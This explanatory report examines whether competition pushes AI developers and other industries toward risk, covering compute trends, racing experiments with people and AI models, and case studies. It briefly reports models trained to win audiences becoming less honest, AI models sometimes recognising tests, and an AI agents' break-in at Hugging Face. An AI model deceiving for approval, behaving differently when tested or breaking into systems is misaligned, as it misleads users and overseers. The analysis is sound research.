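Air pollution from a developer's generators is an externality from the start. Elon Musk's AI company installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, rather than wait for enough power from the grid. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. The county gave the company a permit for 15 that July. Time magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a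 gas that irritates the lungs, had risen by 79% immediately around the site. Peak levels are a poor guide to average exposure, and tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured.

A shortage of grid power made this problem worse by giving the company a reason to run turbines, and no market made it pay the neighbours for polluting their air. Scarcity of a resource that a developer pays for can thus push it towards an alternative that harms people without compensating them. The remedy is a charge or a legal limit on the pollution, which would also remove the unfair advantage of a developer willing to pollute to open its data centre first.

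### What if compute isn't the main brake?

The argument that the contest limits itself is strongest if developers need ever more chips to make progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, meaning the methods for building and training a model, have improved models more than extra compute has in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

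That is little computation for a company of Anthropic's size. The 1.2 million H100-equivalent chips it had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days if each ran at 40% of its top speed. The price of chips can hardly prevent a training run that small, but it does affect how many experiments the company can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve afterwards. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out, so the largest may have needed more operations.

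Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. Each year, developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, about five months of progress in algorithms would make up for a shortage that halved the compute available for training. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ a year from now, so many more firms could do it.

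This matters for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss powerful models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some of its competitive advantage by publishing its training compute figures. Most developers keep theirs secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much compute limits AI development.

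Still, researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, so when that spending slows, algorithmic progress slows too. They assume that software cannot keep improving itself ever faster on a fixed number of chips.

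Some algorithms are also much more useful in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that could not expand its training runs would miss most of that benefit. Davidson still thinks this would slow progress only a little, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much.

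GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli (October 2026), examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. AI systems would have to take over more of the research and do each task with less compute, both quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates that the first is probably happening fast enough, but that the second is borderline. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of his simulations. If that happened, a developer could keep speeding up with the chips it already had, and a rise in chip prices would do little to stop it.

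## Do people and AI models take more risks when they compete?

If prices can't be relied on to stop a race, it matters a lot how the people in it respond when a rival takes risks. The theoretical models in earlier sections assume that each player works out its most profitable move. Experimenters instead pay volunteers to play, and recently they have had AI models play too.

### A race between two players

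In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

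Only winners who had played Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who won after playing Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything.

The rules imply these average earnings for players who never change their minds:

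| A player's average points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason to be careful. At 60% and 90%, the reckless players do much worse.

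Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held among the 338 people in the main analysis. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference that only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

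Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns, so these findings still need to be tested on new data. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe, the coefficient was about 0.61, so the odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high as after a Safe move by the rival. For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to 65%. The coefficient was only 0.28, and narrowly missed significance, in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others in general. Neither figure proves that players copied each other, because a rival's last move may have been a response to the player's earlier moves.

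The evidence that "falling behind", as the title puts it, makes players take more risks is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant only if the analysis also included the player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Even a solid effect might not come from fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher Unsafe payment in every round at no risk.

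A more basic problem is that the researchers varied the danger but never removed the competition, so they could not measure how much risk the same people would have taken without a rival. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, whereas the main worry about an AI race is that it will hurt outsiders.

### AI models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People were in the middle, at 56%.

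The AI models also responded differently to the danger. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, for people from the second round on, and for an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which the most profitable strategies spread through a population.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
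| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |

GPT-5.4-nano resembles people most closely on these averages, but only superficially. Pham and colleagues sorted everyone's opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People's play covered all eleven, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's play fitted none of them.

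In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, but the payments also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

Pham and colleagues warn against describing all this as strategy, because a model can give a valid answer in every round without following the game. They quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current position only 37% of the time and the effect of a move only 22% of the time. Its play also changed in some versions when they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters and set the same game in a different story. They did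 not give this quiz to the seven models in the comparison, most of which are far more capable. The results are a reason to test those models too, but they are not evidence that Claude Opus 5 failed to keep track of the game.

Claude Opus 5 played against a copy of itself, and both copies played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival's last move predicted its next one very well. This looks like tit for tat, but each copy could have produced the same pattern while ignoring the other completely.

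Instructions had a much larger effect than anything the rivals did. Adding a description of the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that uses AI agents to make competitive decisions could therefore make them cautious or reckless by how it words their instructions, at least in a game this simple.

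### Do markets make people care less about harm?

In *Morals and Markets*, a study of harm to third parties, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a laboratory mouse be killed. Some decided alone whether to take €10 or save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. A third group bargained in a larger market. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for the survivors.

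People in the markets were much more willing to let the mouse die. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 to let it die, while 72.2% of those who bargained in pairs would settle for €10 or less. In the larger market, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Markets and individual decisions differed little when the choice involved no moral question. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk explained that traders in a large market can tell themselves "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." People who build AI they consider dangerous often give a similar reason.

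*Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) argues that Falk and Szech labelled their market and non-market settings the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate seldom haggles, but faces a fixed price and decides alone, like the people who were offered €10. The paper also argues that the number of mice killed matters more than what people would have accepted. By that measure the two settings hardly differed, since 45.9% of the mice died when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained in pairs.

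Falk and Szech replied that a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9% of people would accept €10, only about 21% of pairs should contain two of them, so 47.7% was far more than expected. But this calculation leaves out uneven splits, where someone who would take €5 makes a deal with someone who insists on €15.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more serious problem with Falk and Szech's comparison. People who decided alone had chosen once, while traders had bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech had counted the lowest price each trader would accept in any round, so a trader who accepted a low price once counted as willing. Bartling and colleagues tested all four combinations of market or no market and one round or ten. In their experiment, a leprosy patient in India lost a donation for surgery if people took the money. They reproduced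 the original gap when they compared one individual decision with ten rounds of trading, but traced it to the repetition and found no evidence that the market had caused it. They add that earlier experiments on responsible behaviour in markets, including one that Bartling published with Weber and Yao in 2015, did not focus on whether markets themselves change people's values.

If repetition makes people less scrupulous, an AI developer's safety standards might fall even if it had no rivals, because it decides several times a year whether a model is safe enough to release.

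### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

The dispute over the mice shows how much a result can depend on the details of one experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, half with competition and half without. In one design, people were paid for each puzzle they reported solving, and the competitors earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else. In another, some people competed for a £10 prize at a dull task, and then everyone decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

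On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about 0.09 standard deviations, less than half the size psychologists usually call small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied between the experimental designs by more than chance can explain. In Huber and colleagues' standardised analysis, four designs gave strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave strong evidence that it made them behave better. After allowing for chance, the true effect in a randomly chosen design could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.25. A single experiment of this kind, however large, therefore provides little evidence about the effect of competition in general.

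In 26 of the designs, behaving badly also improved a person's chances of winning, as skipping safety tests might in an AI race. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the damage competition did in these designs and in the rest, but they had too few designs to rule out the greater damage one would expect in these 26.

### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also affect AI models through training, if developers reward them for beating other models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model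 on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about each version.

After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time. Real people also chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models' writing became less honest in most respects, despite instructions to stick to the truth. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged as harmful before and after training with the second method.

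| Texts flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

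El and Zou's summary reports relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute rates. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. That change was large and consistent, but Llama's false claims in posts fell by more than a quarter. The summary's 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%. The evidence for this rise is weak, because GPT-4o checked the texts three times and found identical rates for the trained and untrained models in two of those checks.

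The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading pitches and populism still increased, but on average, false campaign claims did not change and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

The simulated customers could not look up a product or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check facts and punish false claims, which might make honesty the better strategy. People who trust markets rely on this restraint, but the experiment leaves it out. The restraint would work better against an invented claim that a smartwatch case is made of silicone, one of El and Zou's examples, than against a false death toll in a post that readers enjoy and never check.

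The experiment also does not isolate the effect of rivalry between companies, because each model competed against its own second draft. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. Rivals may force a company to train harder for approval, but El and Zou did not vary the number of rivals. They also did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen drafts, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself.

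### From players to companies

A company could be more or less careful than the volunteers in these games. It has a reputation to protect and employees who can object, while the volunteers were anonymous and risked a few pounds. But many people take part in a company's decisions, and Breyer and Weimann note that people may feel less responsible for a choice they share. Experiments with a £2 prize also can't show how an executive would weigh a market worth billions against a small chance of disaster.

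Experiments that randomly assign people to compete also leave out one of the main ways competition could do harm. They measure how competition changes a given person's behaviour, but in a market, competition also determines which firms stay in business. Suppose that one firm in ten is already careless and that carelessness helps it grow. Careless firms would then supply more and more of the market even if competition never changed how any firm behaved, a process Alexander warned of. The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't quickly corrupt most people, but weaker evidence against a race to the bottom among companies.

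Laboratory games are more useful for comparing rules. If players do respond to a rival's last move, both careful and reckless behaviour could spread, and what rivals can see of each other's work would matter a great deal. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown would stop unsafe play from spreading. A game closer to the worry about AI would also have some people develop the technology without a rival and make someone outside the game bear the losses from setbacks.

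## What happened to safety when other industries became more competitive?

Economists have also studied what competition did to quality in real industries, and the results point both ways.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

Drivers in New York State have to take their cars to a licensed garage for an emissions test, which should keep the worst polluters off the road. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage can earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

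In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, about 7,000 out of every 100,000 would normally fail, and one more rival let about 70 of those through.

The effect of competition on pass rates was slightly larger after Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's age, mileage, model and neighbourhood, which suggests that it did not arise because garages cluster where people drive better cars. Having rivals nearby did not make garages more lenient if they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so had no customers to lose. Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.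 New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did.

The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults just before a test, but this also resets several indicators that take a good deal of driving to set again. Cars from model years up to 2000 could pass with two indicators still unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, so the trick worked much better on older cars. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars. Garages had customers to please in both cases, so the stricter test seems to have stopped competition from doing harm.

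### Two attempts at hospital competition

In 1991, the British government began making public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities, which bargained over price and knew little about the quality of care. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) counted each hospital's rivals within 30 minutes' drive and followed death rates from heart attacks until 1999, by which time the government was discouraging competition. They found that competition raised these death rates but shortened waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had let unmeasured quality decline to improve the waiting times that buyers could see.

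England tried hospital competition again in 2006, when it let patients choose between five hospitals and fixed the price of almost every treatment. The government also published waiting times and, from 2007, death rates and infection rates. Hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less, so they had to provide better care or at least appear to.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 160 hospitals before and after this reform. Heart-attack death rates were higher where hospitals had more competition before the reform, but lower there afterwards. Overall hospital death rates reversed in the same way. Patients in more competitive areas also went home sooner and cost no more to treat.

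People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so competition would have had to improve their care indirectly, through better management of the whole hospital. The government was also giving successful hospitals more control over their money, which may have helped too. Bevan and Skellern, of the London School of Economics, questioned whether the evidence justified extending competition further. Most of the American studies that Gaynor and colleagues review also found that competition between hospitals with fixed prices improved quality, but one in the Los Angeles area found the opposite.

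When prices are fixed, hospitals and garages that test car emissions must both compete on what their customers value. Patients want to get well, which the public also wants, but drivers want a certificate even if their cars pollute the air for everyone else.

### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal board decided which interstate routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. When the government removed these controls, critics feared that cheap fares would lead airlines to skimp on safety. They also worried about small towns, where commuter airlines with worse safety records were likely to replace the large carriers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set safety rules and inspect airlines.

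Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, compares the number of passengers killed per million boardings:

| Airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Established large airlines | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 20 largest commuter airlines | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Next 30 commuter airlines | 3.27 | 1.21 |
| Other commuter airlines | 13.32 | 4.08 |
| New interstate airlines | – | 1.12 |

Flying was already becoming safer before 1978, thanks to better equipment and training, so the figures can't show that competition helped. They also give no sign that it stopped this progress. The new airlines' death rate was almost four times that of the established ones, but Oster considers their record hard to judge because they had so few accidents.

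The commuter airlines' record suggests that safety rules mattered more than competition. In 1978, the FAA tightened its requirements for these airlines' maintenance, equipment and pilots, through an effort that began years earlier and was unrelated to deregulation. The 20 largest commuter airlines already met the new standards, and their death rate barely changed before the mid-1980s. Death rates fell by more than 60% at the smaller airlines, which had more to improve.

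### Do banks gamble when they lose market power?

American banks ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after decades of relative calm. Keeley (1990) tested whether competition was to blame in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. His theory was that competition encourages banks to take risks by reducing the value of their charters, the licences that entitle their owners to future profits. Suppose a risky investment has an equal chance of earning the owners 30 or ruining the bank. If the charter is worth 40, the investment loses them 5 on average, so they refuse it. If competition reduces the charter's value to 20, they gain 5 on average and take the risk. Depositors have little reason to object because the government insures their money.

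Keeley tested the theory in a 1988 working paper on 85 large banking groups between 1970 and 1986, and found evidence linking falling charter values to greater risk. But safe and risky banks paid the same rate for government deposit insurance, which made risk-taking more attractive. Someone who trusts markets could therefore blame the insurance for the harm.

That explanation doesn't work for the late nineteenth century, when America had no deposit insurance, central bank or bailouts. Founding a national bank took twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares towns that a new census put just above 6,000 people with towns that stayed just below. The requirement applied only to new banks, so any change among existing banks was a response to actual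 or possible rivals.

In towns above the line, where entry was harder, existing banks' lending grew 13 to 15 percentage points less over the next decade. These banks were also about 5 percentage points less likely to fail, though the exact size of that gap is doubtful because only about 4% of banks failed on average. Lending also differed in towns where the number of banks had not changed, which suggests that the threat of a new rival was enough to affect it. But Carlson and colleagues also found a benefit from competition, since towns where entry was easier had higher farm output per person. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024), in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"*, repeated the analysis and mostly confirmed it, though the results depended partly on which towns they included and which other factors they controlled for.

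Competition can also make banks safer. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) called the existing evidence "mixed" and argued that banks may become riskier when they have fewer rivals. A bank with few rivals can charge more interest on loans, which gives borrowers a stronger reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows 100 from a bank and can choose between a safe project that earns 120 and a gamble that has a 30% chance of earning 150 and otherwise earns nothing. If the gamble fails, the business goes bankrupt and the bank gets nothing back. At 5% interest, the business keeps 15 from the safe project and an average of 13.5 from the gamble. At 10%, it keeps 10 from the safe project and an average of 12 from the gamble, so the higher rate makes the gamble more attractive than the safe project.

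Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò (2007) later tested this theory and found no trade-off between competition and stability. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship in either direction. Opposite effects in different markets could cancel out in this average, so it doesn't refute the finding about nineteenth-century towns. But it is a good reason not to treat banking as proof that competition makes firms reckless.

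### Racing to publish

Scientists compete to publish first because whoever does gets most of the credit for a discovery. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the 3D shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The Protein Data Bank, a public database, gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how finely the experiment resolved its details.

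Hill and Stein used what scientists knew before starting a project to predict how often others would cite the result. They compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical promising structure was worse than roughly three quarters of the unpromising ones.

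The link between promise and poor quality changed little when researchers allowed for how hard each protein was to study. It was weaker among publicly funded groups whose task was to map a wide variety of structures, and who had less reason to care about being first. In a survey experiment, scientists from several fields favoured faster work and fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. Together, these results are strong evidence that the race itself lowered quality.

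Later researchers recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. According to AEI, an American think tank, cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with the smaller of two engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a statistical study that linked cheating by carmakers to fiercer competition, measured partly by the number of similar models available to buyers.

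But Volkswagen was one of the largest carmakers in an industry with few big firms. Rivalry may have given it a reason to cheat, but it was able to cheat because it knew in advance what the official laboratory test involved and could design a car to pass.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, new flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had developed the plane in a hurry to compete with a fuel-efficient new version of the Airbus A320. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that this competition had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down what was new about the plane.

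Boeing seems to have been in a race that ended in disaster, but Airbus was its only large rival, and an unhappy airline might have had to wait years for Airbus planes. The FAA had also left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. With more rivals, Boeing might have lost customers sooner or rushed even more. We can't tell which from this case, but it does show that a race between only two firms can be dangerous.

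### Four conditions that separate the cases

Competition seems to do least harm when buyers can judge quality and are the ones who suffer if it is poor, when an outside body inspects the work, and when people can survive a failure and learn from it. These conditions are based on a handful of industries whose results were already known, so they are a rough guide rather than a tested theory.

| | Can buyers judge quality? | Do buyers suffer if it is poor? | Does an outside body check it? | Can people recover and learn? | Result of competition |
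|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | Very little | Yes, but older cars made cheating easy | Mostly | More cheating |
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | Partly | Yes, but only after the work | Yes, at a cost | Faster but poorer work |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Hospitals can | Probably fewer deaths |
| US airlines after 1978 | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Airlines can | No clear harm |

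The protein structures meet most of the conditions, but their quality still fell. Buyers' knowledge offers little protection if the reward goes to whoever finishes first, which is a particular worry for AI.

Customers notice everyday faults in AI models but seldom see rarer dangers. Published safety tests reveal those dangers only if models behave the same way in use as they do in the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them than on the road, and AI models can sometimes recognise a test too.

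Even well-informed customers may want something that endangers others. A programmer may prefer an agent that works without asking permission, and a criminal prefers a model that never refuses a request. Like New York's garages, a developer can win such customers by being lenient, while other people bear much of the risk.

Outside inspection of AI is much weaker than in aviation. Developers face some disclosure rules and voluntary audits, but no American law requires a regulator to approve a new model the way the FAA approves a new aircraft. Who chooses the inspector also matters. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that credit ratings rose and became less informative after a third rating agency entered the market. If AI developers could choose and pay their own inspectors, the inspectors might compete by being lenient. A regulator could prevent this by assigning inspectors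 and paying them from a common fund.

Developers could not learn from an existential catastrophe, but they can recover and learn from everyday faults and small security breaches. The aviation industry learns from near misses as well as crashes. Airlines voluntarily share safety information, which Oster considers critical to their progress. Lawsuits can discourage such sharing in both aviation and AI. Developers could share what they learn from incidents such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But Boeing did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash, even though it had more than four months after the first. AI developers may have even less time to learn, because they replace their models within months and a stronger model may fail in a new way.

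## Have AI developers taken more risk because of their rivals?

Outsiders who want to know whether competition has made AI developers careless mostly have to rely on published policies, news reports and what staff say when they leave, whereas congressional investigators could read Boeing's internal documents. To make a convincing case, outsiders would have to show that a developer weakened a safeguard, that a rival had given it a reason to, and that it acted for that reason.

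The timing of a developer's decision is, on its own, weak evidence that a rival prompted it. If a developer has four rivals and each releases a major model every three months, one comes out about every 23 days, so almost anything the developer does will come soon after a rival's release. The developer's own explanation is better evidence, but a company that wants to relax a costly rule has a reason to blame its rivals, because that sounds better than blaming the cost.

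### The rush after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had similar chatbots but had mostly kept them from the public. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. A month later, Bloomberg reported that one employee had begged colleagues not to launch Bard, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it wasn't ready.

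If Bloomberg's report is right, Google hurried past its own reviewers because of a rival's launch. The harm was mainly to users, who got false or bizarre answers. Customers notice such faults, and Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations within two weeks of launch. Competition seems to have caused the carelessness here, and complaints from users helped correct it.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

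In April 2025, OpenAI revised the policy it uses to test models for dangerous capabilities and decide what safeguards they need. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce any adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

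An example with invented numbers shows how much the clause could allow. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. A criminal will probably use the rival's model. OpenAI could then lower its own rate to 60% and argue that it had added little to the overall risk and was still more careful than its rival. That argument has some merit, but if the rival later improved its safeguards to 99%, criminals would switch to OpenAI's model. By then, a third developer with a similar clause could have lowered its safeguards too.

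OpenAI made a plan for weakening safeguards, but that doesn't mean it has weakened them. It promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it makes one.

The evidence on testing times is more worrying but harder to interpret. The Decoder noted that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers who once had months to examine a model now sometimes had only days, and people familiar with the change blamed competition. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still do "deep dives".

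Automated tests can run quickly, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But these tests find only the faults they were written to detect, and people need time to look for new ones. If proved, the allegations in the lawsuits about OpenAI's one-week safety tests would settle the question for at least one model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt the industry-wide measures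 on its own.

Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators' help.

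This case is the most direct evidence that competition changed a developer's commitments. But Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which doesn't fit the usual story of a race. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen". In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms that would both rather wait may still rush because each expects the other to.

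Anthropic replaced the old promise with several that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
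| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it is at least as careful as they are |
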